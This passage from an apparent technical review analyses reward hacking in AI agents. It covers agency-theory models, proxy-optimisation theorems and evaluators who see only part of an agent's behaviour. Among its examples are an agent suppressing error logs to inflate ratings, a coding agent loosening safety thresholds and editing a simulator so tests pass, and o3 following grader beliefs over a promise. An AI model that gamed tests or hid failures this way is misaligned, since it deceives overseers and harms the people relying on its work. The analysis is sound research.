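The 2016 remark also assumes that a trained agent will pursue the reward its designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a conflict of interest can arise after training starts, even if the system had no interests to begin with. Once its behaviour follows a stated reward that differs from what people value, it can earn more of that reward at their expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic", to distinguish them from hypothetical ones that would resist shutdown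 or rewrite their own rewards. The multitask model can therefore apply to an agent without desires, as long as training makes its effort follow the score.

### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, try to prove that it must apply. In their model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, q₁ to q_N, and the principal values the weighted sum Σ wᵢqᵢ. The evaluation covers only K of these dimensions. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort, B, among all N. Effort eᵢ on a dimension produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. In the invoice case, reading dates is a scored dimension and exporting them is an unscored one.

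They assume that the agent divides its effort as if it were maximising Σ w̃ᵢ·gᵢ(eᵢ), with these effective weights:

w̃ᵢ = λ·rᵢ + (1 − λ)·wᵢ for a scored dimension,

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)·wᵢ for an unscored one.

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation gives to dimension i. The "alignment gap" λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, and 1 − λ reflects how far the agent has internalised the principal's own objective. The implied terms of the vase example enter the model through 1 − λ, since an agent that goes around the vase without being rewarded for it must have a λ below 1.

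The main result, proved by contradiction, is that the agent puts less effort into every unscored dimension than the principal would want, as long as both the ideal division of effort and the agent's division give every dimension some effort.

1. In the ideal division, moving a little effort from one dimension to another gains nothing, so wᵢ·gᵢ′(eᵢ) has the same value, μ, for every dimension. In the agent's division, w̃ᵢ·gᵢ′(eᵢ) likewise has a common value, μ*. These two numbers are the budget multipliers, the value of one more unit of effort to the principal and to the agent.
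2. Let Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index. It equals 1 − λ for every unscored dimension and is higher for every scored one.
3. Suppose that some unscored dimension gets at least its ideal effort. Because returns diminish, its gᵢ′ is then no higher than in the ideal division, which requires μ* ≤ (1 − λ)·μ.
4. With μ* that low, every other unscored dimension also gets at least its ideal effort, and every scored dimension gets more than its ideal effort. The total exceeds the budget, which is impossible.

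Since only one division is ideal, the agent's division produces less total value.

In this example, three dimensions each have a weight of 1, and quality is the square root of effort. With a budget of 3, the ideal is one unit of effort on each, for a total value of 3. If the evaluation scores only two of the dimensions, each with a weight of 1.2, and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1.1, 1.1 and 0.5. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its budget in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1.21 : 1.21 : 0.25. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with a scoring weight of 0.9.

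| | Effort on each scored dimension | Effort on the unscored dimension | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal division | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Scoring weight 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.28 | 2.86 |
| Scoring weight 0.9 | 1.32 | 0.36 | 2.90 |

When the scoring weight is 1.2, effort on the unscored dimension falls by 72%, but total value falls by less than 5%. The initial effort produces most of the quality, so 0.28 units still yield a quality of 0.53, and the effort that moves to the scored dimensions adds some value there.

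The small loss also depends on treating the job's value as the sum of the three qualities. If the value were their product, the same division of effort would lose about 28%. A program that reads every date but crashes on export is closer to the product case.

### A forecast with the wrong threshold

Wang and Huang suggest that developers could compute the index Dᵢ before deploying a system. An employer rarely knows how a performance measure responds to each kind of work, but a developer can often find out by differentiating the reward model. Wang and Huang's example is sycophancy. If a reward model gives more weight to pleasing the user than the principal would, the index for pleasing the user is above 1, and they predict that the system will put too much effort into it. Their corollary also predicts too little effort on any scored dimension with an index below 1.

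The last row of the table is a counterexample to the corollary. A scoring weight of 0.9 gives an index of 0.95, but effort on each scored dimension rises from 1 to about 1.32 because effort moves there from the unscored dimension. Even a scoring weight of 0.1 would leave the scored dimensions with 1.06 units each. The corollary can also fail in the other direction. If the two scoring weights are 1.2 and 5, the first dimension has an index of 1.1 but gets only about 0.35 units, because most of the budget goes to the second.

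The correct threshold follows from the first step of the proof. A dimension gets more than its ideal effort exactly when

Dᵢ > μ*/μ.

With the scoring weight of 0.9, μ* is about 0.41 and μ is 0.5, so 0.95 is above the threshold of about 0.83. The correction makes the index less convenient because μ* depends on all the weights, so a developer cannot tell from one dimension's index whether that dimension will get too much effort. The index still ranks dimensions that are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, with the unscored ones last.

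### What the claim of inevitability rests on

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as a structural equilibrium that holds for any training method, but their result depends on more than their axioms. They say that no alignment researcher should be able to deny the axioms, and most are hard to dispute: quality has several aspects, evaluation is finite, computation is limited, and training has some effect. The result also requires their formula for the effective weights, which contains further assumptions.

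The formula gives unscored dimensions no reward. But an evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality has can still reward every aspect of quality. The single number Σ wᵢqᵢ does this, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort exactly as the principal wishes. In reply to the objection that one overall score could cover everything, Wang and Huang point out that a single score lets an agent optimise in only one direction, but that direction may be the right one. As in Baker's model, how well a measure works depends on the angle between it and the objective. The theorem requires some valued quality that has no effect on the score. This condition fairly describes many test suites, but it has to be shown in each case.

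The model also assumes that work on one dimension does nothing for another. Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning might improve accuracy and coherence together, and they assert without proof that such overlap would weaken the distortion but not remove it. If the easiest way to pass the date tests were to read the export module, for example, the agent would do some of the unscored work while doing the scored work. Because the modeled agent always spends its whole budget, the model describes how an agent divides its effort but cannot represent one that stops early to save tokens.

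A second theorem concerns agents with many tools. Each tool and each pair of interacting tools adds a way for the work to go wrong, so T tools create at least T + α·T(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage therefore approaches zero as tools are added, unless evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

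Wang and Huang conclude that hacking becomes more severe without bound, but this does not follow from their model. If the evaluation scores no dimensions, every effective weight shrinks by the same factor and the agent divides its effort ideally. With equally valuable dimensions, square-root returns and effective weights of 1.1 and 0.5, the loss peaks at about 7%, when roughly a third of the dimensions are scored, and disappears as coverage falls to zero. This odd result is not a reason to stop evaluating, because it comes from holding λ constant, which assumes that an agent would absorb the principal's objective equally well however little of its work anyone assessed.

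The theorems also assume a fixed evaluation. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent would gain more from making its work hard to assess than from improving it, but they say they have not proved this.

### Training selects policies and does not pay them

The effective weights describe an agent that acts as if it were partly pursuing its score. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents will not, in general, be "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An employee might well have that preference about wages. But a reward only guides adjustments to the network, and the agent does not receive it as a worker receives pay.

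Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers an adjustment that strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so. Those computations are mostly about rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training will not have given it a tendency to press the button. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly.

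Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who maximise it. Training also selects for whatever accompanied reward. If the goal in every training room is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a policy of doing whatever the agent expects to earn reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. The two would score equally only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another researcher, Steve Byrnes, replied that a slightly higher reward might not be decisive, because other features of training can favour one policy over another.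 Christiano's objection is strongest where there is a specification gap, because the reward then differs from the task.

Turner also noted that he had not analysed language models, which train on a large amount of text before reinforcement learning and so already have some representation of what a grader is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether such models act on their beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented papers, news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does, and it is positive if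 the model follows the grader.

The gap grew during a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed near zero. Late in the run, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also heavily influenced whether it kept a promise not to use a restricted tool. As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

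The o3 versions came from a single run without safety training. The test also does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Still, the result is evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it believes is rewarded, so Turner's conclusion is harder to assume for language models.

Even if Turner is right, much of the distortion argument still holds. Wang and Huang assume only that the agent behaves as if it were maximising the weighted sum. In the invoice case, attempts that inspect the export module score no better than attempts that skip it, so training does not strengthen the inspection, and a length penalty would weaken it. So the agent can end up neglecting the export without representing the reward.

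The parts of contract theory that rely on anticipation fit trained systems less well. A worker can respond to a new bonus the day it is announced, but a policy shaped only by past rewards will not change until someone retrains it, unless it has come to act on its own estimate of what is rewarded. The risk premium in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also has no obvious counterpart, because the network does not need compensation to stay in the job.

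### Who responds to the payment

Some researchers nevertheless want to apply contract theory to AI agents largely unchanged. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, consider systems in which one language model assigns subtasks to others. The supervising model cannot see everything in the others' context windows, so there is hidden information. They answer the objection that language models may not be rational by saying that developers train them to optimise objective functions. Turner disputes this step, because a system optimised by training need not itself optimise anything. Rauba and colleagues also admit that a "contract" with a language model is ill-defined, and suggest that the model's public release might serve as one.

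Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose modelling an AI agent as maximising its payment minus its costs. They acknowledge that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them, and that it is unclear how AI agents respond to incentives. Their evidence is that Anthropic's Claude Code began to perform worse on complex engineering tasks. Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as an agent economising in a way that raises profit. But people at Anthropic made both changes, so the example is better evidence about the company than about the model.

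The employment model fits an AI company well, because the company pays for the computing and its customers often can't see which model produced an answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a contract that would lead a profit-maximising provider to use the best of three models. The customer pays $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it, but puts a short answer through a costly inspection and pays $0.47 if it compares well with a reference answer. In calculations based on benchmark data, this contract left the customer 14% better off than the closest simpler one. A developer can use the same contract to make a network try harder only by turning the payments into rewards and training the network on them.

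### Whether the losses stay bounded

Economists have also used agency theory to argue about how bad AI agents' failures could become. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) responds to Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals ever more effectively and people gradually lose control. When a principal cannot see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can earn extra income, called agency rent. Hanson expects these rents, and the principal's losses, to grow roughly in proportion to the activity. An agent that does twice as much would waste about twice as much potential, but the principal would still be better off overall.

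He adds that the literature has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. A twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers is not obviously worse off when the candidates are more capable. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for it.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined whether the literature can support this argument. They found that the literature's results depend heavily on the details of each model. They searched extensively and asked specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which may not hold for a very powerful AI system. They were less concerned about the assumption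 that agents work for wages, because computing resources could replace money.

The assumption most relevant to a specification gap is that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine reverses ocean acidification with a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that such a case is easy to model. Economists have paid it little attention because the conclusion follows so directly, and he warned against taking that lack of attention as evidence that it cannot happen. Christiano told them that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. He is concerned about what AI systems might eventually do with the influence they gain from ordinary rents, which agency theory does not cover.

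Hanson replied in the comments that they had overstated his position, since he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with the other side. He said that critics could call any theory brittle and limited. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained a large share of agency problems.

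He is right that unawareness is common, but losses in the standard models are modest only because the principal knows everything the agent could do. A principal who can foresee the agent's best response to every contract will never sign one that leaves them worse off than hiring nobody, however clever the agent is. That protection disappears when the agent can do something the principal never considered. The key-value store that kept no values is a small example, and in that case the researchers noticed the problem and could discard the program.

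For work of that kind, it seems reasonable to assume by default that losses are proportional to activity, because a customer who finds a bad patch can reject it and use another agent. The assumption is less safe when the customer discovers the failure late or cannot undo it, for example when the firm's program has been writing wrong dates into its accounts for a year.

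## Theorems on optimising an imperfect measure

Most theorems on imperfect measures concern an agent that optimises a fixed measure ever harder while nobody compares the result with the objective. Further optimisation may keep helping, stop helping, or undo earlier gains, depending on what is wrong with the measure.

### Omitted qualities that share resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe a world with L attributes that a person values. The person always wants more of each, but a resource constraint limits which combinations are possible. A robot receives a proxy that covers fewer than L attributes and keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

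If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on a scored attribute and raise the proxy further. In Baker's model the agent merely puts no effort into the unmeasured task, whereas this robot reduces what was already there.

This need not hurt the person. Suppose two attributes, s₁ and s₂, start at 0 and share a budget that keeps s₁ + s₂ from exceeding 0. The proxy counts only s₁. If utility is s₁ + s₂, the robot can move resources from s₂ to s₁ forever without changing the total. If each attribute instead contributes 1 − e^(−s), each further gain in s₁ adds less utility and each further cut in s₂ removes more. Moving one unit lowers total utility from 0 to −1.1, and moving five lowers it to about −146.

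Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level u, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. The condition holds, for example, if the utility that an attribute yields per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical requirements are met.

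The proviso about how far an attribute can fall matters a great deal. If s₂ could not go below −1, the loss in the example would stop at 1.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's illustration is a content recommender whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the proxy rises, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. A site that started with 10 units of diversity and nothing else would end up better off than it began.

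Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies, assuming that returns diminish smoothly:

- **Freezing what the proxy omits.** If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, each gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. The difficulty is that the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed.
- **Updating the proxy.** The person can replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, so the safest choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most guarantees improvement for a while. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to replace the proxy in time.
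- **Doing both.** If each proxy pairs the attributes that matter most with those that matter least and the robot freezes the rest, the process converges to the best possible state.

### Measures that never rank two policies wrongly

A more demanding question is whether an imperfect measure can be safe however the agent goes about optimising it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

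J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the measured return can never lower the true one. Two cases are trivially unhackable: rewards that rank all policies identically, and a reward that is indifferent between all policies, paired with any other.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, designers can safely leave rooms out of the proxy only if those rooms are together worth no more than any single room they include.

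Even the safe proxy fails once the robot can act at random. For example, suppose one robot cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first robot scores higher on the proxy (0.6 against 0.5) but has a lower true value (0.6 against 1.5).

The general proof is geometric. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. In Baker's terms, any angle between the measure and the objective, however small, is enough to create this conflict. Over all stochastic policies, only the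 trivial cases avoid it.

The result still holds if we consider only policies that come close to the best proxy score, or only policies that nearly always take one preferred action in each state, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a non-trivial unhackable proxy does exist. We can find one by gradually rotating the true reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before they would swap places in the ranking.

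*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missed by Skalse and colleagues, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal. The paper also extends the impossibility result to world models, the learned simulations in which some agents plan. Even with a perfect reward, an inaccurate simulation can rank two policies in the wrong order, and for large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. For world models, even a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe non-trivial case.

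Knowing that a safe proxy exists also does little to help a designer find one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) establishes unhackability for only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under the repaired proxy. If the second policy scores higher than the reference on the repaired proxy, it does no worse on the true reward. A developer who plans to deploy only the final policy may not need much more.

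Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, even if the agent would never find it. For instance, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. They stress that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Picking the best score from many candidates

A measure can cover everything that matters and still contain error. Suppose an agent writes many candidate patches and keeps the one with the highest score, U = V + X, where V is the patch's true quality and X is an independent error. Both V and X are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

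1. The variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58.
3. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score, so on average half of the winning score is quality. The winner's true quality is about 2.29.

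| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

If the variances differ, the genuine share of the score is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which equals the squared correlation between the two. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives the same share, calls the remainder "pure gaming" and concludes that stronger optimisation does not help. The table contradicts that conclusion, because the winner's true quality keeps rising while the genuine share stays at one half. "Gaming" is also too strong a term, since the remainder is luck. The overestimate does grow with a longer search, so a firm that took the score at face value would be more disappointed.

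### When rare errors dominate

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the conclusion changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

For example, suppose true quality is distributed as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. Among 1,000 candidates, the largest error is typically near 40 and exceeds the next largest by about 10, far more than the candidates differ in quality. The winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, so its true quality averages about 0.1 instead of 2.3. With a million candidates, it averages less than 0.01, so the longer search finds a worse patch on average.

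Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in a score is independent of quality and has sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of whatever passes falls back towards the unselected average as the required score rises. If the independent error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound.

Training usually adjusts a model's probabilities rather than picking from a list, and developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. The standard penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting version.

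With the 1/x² error, the original model produces an error above 10,000 once in 100 million answers. A model that produces one once in 1,000 answers has an average reward higher by at least about 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.01. It behaves normally 99.9% of the time and is no better than the original. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them, and Kwa and colleagues think training with an ordinary KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of policy.

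Weakening the KL penalty raises true quality when errors are light-tailed and independent. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes training on human feedback as "exponential tilting" of this kind. For the normal distributions in the table, the tilt raises average quality and average error by the same amount, so half of the gain in reward again comes from higher quality.

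Independence between error and quality is a strong assumption, and an error that merely averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The grader scores answers without error if their quality is above 1 or below −1, but adds normal noise with standard deviation 2 to the mediocre answers in between. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0. The limit is actually 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers, but their conclusion holds because average quality no longer grows without bound.

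Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with one of the two. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one of the random samples was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence for 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, so it was a poor exploit. In training experiments, true quality can nevertheless fall under heavy optimisation, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality.

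When a test suite is the measure, the score is the share of tests passed, which cannot exceed 1 and so has no heavy tail. But once several patches to invoice software pass every test, a sound repair and one that crashes on export have the same score. The quality of the chosen patch then depends on how common sound repairs are among the patches that pass.

### Correlation under a reference policy

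Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the objective in behaviour they have seen or can imagine. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a hackable proxy on this. A proxy is r-correlated if, over the states and actions that a base policy visits, its correlation with the true reward is r > 0. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

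In one traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. The optimised cars block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers rarely block ramps, so the original correlation contained almost no information about this behaviour.

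Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much the two policies differ in the states they reach and the actions they take there. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the agent does anything that the base policy never does, there is no guarantee.

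The bound suggests penalising χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The model above that exploited a huge error once in 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 0.01 but a χ² divergence of about 100. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that policies reach, because similar actions can lead to very different ones. In their simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually takes glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

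They tested the idea in several environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
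| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three settings. It also achieved about 85% of the improvement available from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation. These results are for the penalty strength that performed best on the true reward among those tried, so a developer who lacks the true reward would have to choose the strength some other way.

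### How large the loss is

Two proxies can both be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition and lead to very different losses. In the cleaning example, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen is hackable over stochastic policies, but the robot that maximises it cleans the whole house and no value is lost. A proxy that gives nothing for the kitchen and deducts a tiny amount for effort is also hackable, but the robot that maximises it skips the kitchen and a third of the value is lost.

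*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) attempts a more general claim about severe losses. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could patch either fault once they noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance.

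Their theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if a highly capable agent is to optimise it safely. This minimum is the product of two factors:

- **The difficulty of identifying a safe outcome.** This grows as safe outcomes become rarer among those an agent would reach by optimising an arbitrary goal.
- **The number of alternatives needed.** If even the most attainable outcome has only a probability p of being achievable, this factor is 1/p.

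Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 (with an allowance for variation), and p is one in a million. The minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that describing one outcome takes terabytes and that a safe proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes, which would be prohibitive. The theorem is compatible with either figure because the sizes of the two factors are inputs to it.

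The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it gently enough. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, but a developer would still have to find them.

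*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) is more pessimistic. It reviews results in which the relative thickness of the tails determines whether optimisation stays useful, becomes useless or does harm. It argues that nobody can know in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose systems. This uncertainty does not by itself make harm the most likely case. Kwa and colleagues' samples are some evidence against heavy tails in two reward models, though they measured rewards rather than errors.

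Laidlaw and colleagues' r is one of the easier quantities in these theorems to estimate for a real system. A developer could have experts grade a sample of ordinary behaviour and compare their grades with the proxy. With this estimate and one of χ², the developer could judge how far training can go before the guarantee no longer holds, but not how much is lost beyond that point. The estimate of r would also be wrong if the experts missed part of the behaviour they were grading.

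## Theory of evaluators who see only part of the agent's behaviour

Experts can grade only the behaviour they see. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands while the person rating its work reads a short log, so many of its choices are hidden actions in Arrow's sense. When the measure is a person's approval, it depends on what that person believes happened, and the agent's actions can change those beliefs. Theorems about a fixed measure don't cover this problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what training on human feedback produces in this situation.

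### Scoring what the evaluator believes

Let s be everything that happens in one run of the agent, and let o(s) be the part the evaluator sees. The true return G(s) is what the run is worth to an evaluator who knows everything about it. An evaluator who sees only o(s) has a belief B(s′ | o(s)), the probability that the actual run was s′, and values the run at the average over these possibilities:

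G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′.

Averaging G over the runs that a policy π produces gives its true value, J(π). Averaging G_obs gives its estimated value, J_obs(π).

Raters usually compare two runs instead of assigning numbers. Lang and colleagues assume that a rater prefers the first run with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)), where d is its estimated return minus that of the second, and β measures how consistently the rater chooses. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference, so unlimited comparisons would determine G_obs up to a constant. A training procedure designed for raters who see everything uses G_obs in place of G, and therefore favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

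For example, suppose an agent installs software successfully 60% of the time. Success is worth 1 and failure −1. With honest logs, the true and estimated values are both 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Now suppose the agent suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves a silent log. An evaluator who thinks a silent log means success with probability 0.9 values it at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The estimated value rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, while the true value is still 0.2.

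A more suspicious evaluator would not solve the problem here. Suppressing errors raises the estimate whenever the evaluator values a silent log above −1, which it does if it sees any chance of success. Honest logging can score higher only if the evaluator considers a hidden failure worse than a visible one. In Lang and colleagues' version, a visible failure scores −5, a hidden one scores −(5 + r), and a silent log can also mean that the agent never tried, which scores 0. Honest logging then scores higher only if the evaluator, seeing a silent log, assigns a hidden failure a probability above 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% when r = 1.

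### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's mistakes into two parts:

- **Overestimation error**, E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), is the amount by which a run looks better than it is.
- **Underestimation error**, E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), is the amount by which it looks worse than it is.

In the example, each hidden failure has an overestimation error of 1.8, so the average over all runs is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72.

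A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its estimated value are both higher than those of a reference policy. The definition does not require intent to deceive. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than those of the reference policy, which typically means that it gives up some true value to look good. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

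The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" compares a policy π_obs that is optimal for the estimated value but not for the true one with a policy π* that is optimal for the true value but not for the estimated one. It states that, relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

1. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy's runs, E⁺ − E⁻ therefore equals J_obs − J.
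2. Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its J_obs − J is larger.
3. Its average E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Step 2 supplies the other condition in each definition.

Suppressing errors in the first example is deceptive inflation, but the theorem does not apply because suppression does not change the true value. If hiding a failure carried a further penalty of 0.1, the true value would fall to 0.16 and the theorem would apply.

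The theorem is close to an accounting identity, and it does not say how much value is lost. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate it as an inequality that does give a limit:

J(π*) − J(π_obs) ≤ [J_obs(π_obs) − J(π_obs)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)].

The loss is at most how much the evaluator overrates the trained policy minus how much they overrate the best one. An evaluator who overrates every policy by the same amount therefore loses nothing.

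### Trust and suspicion can both fail

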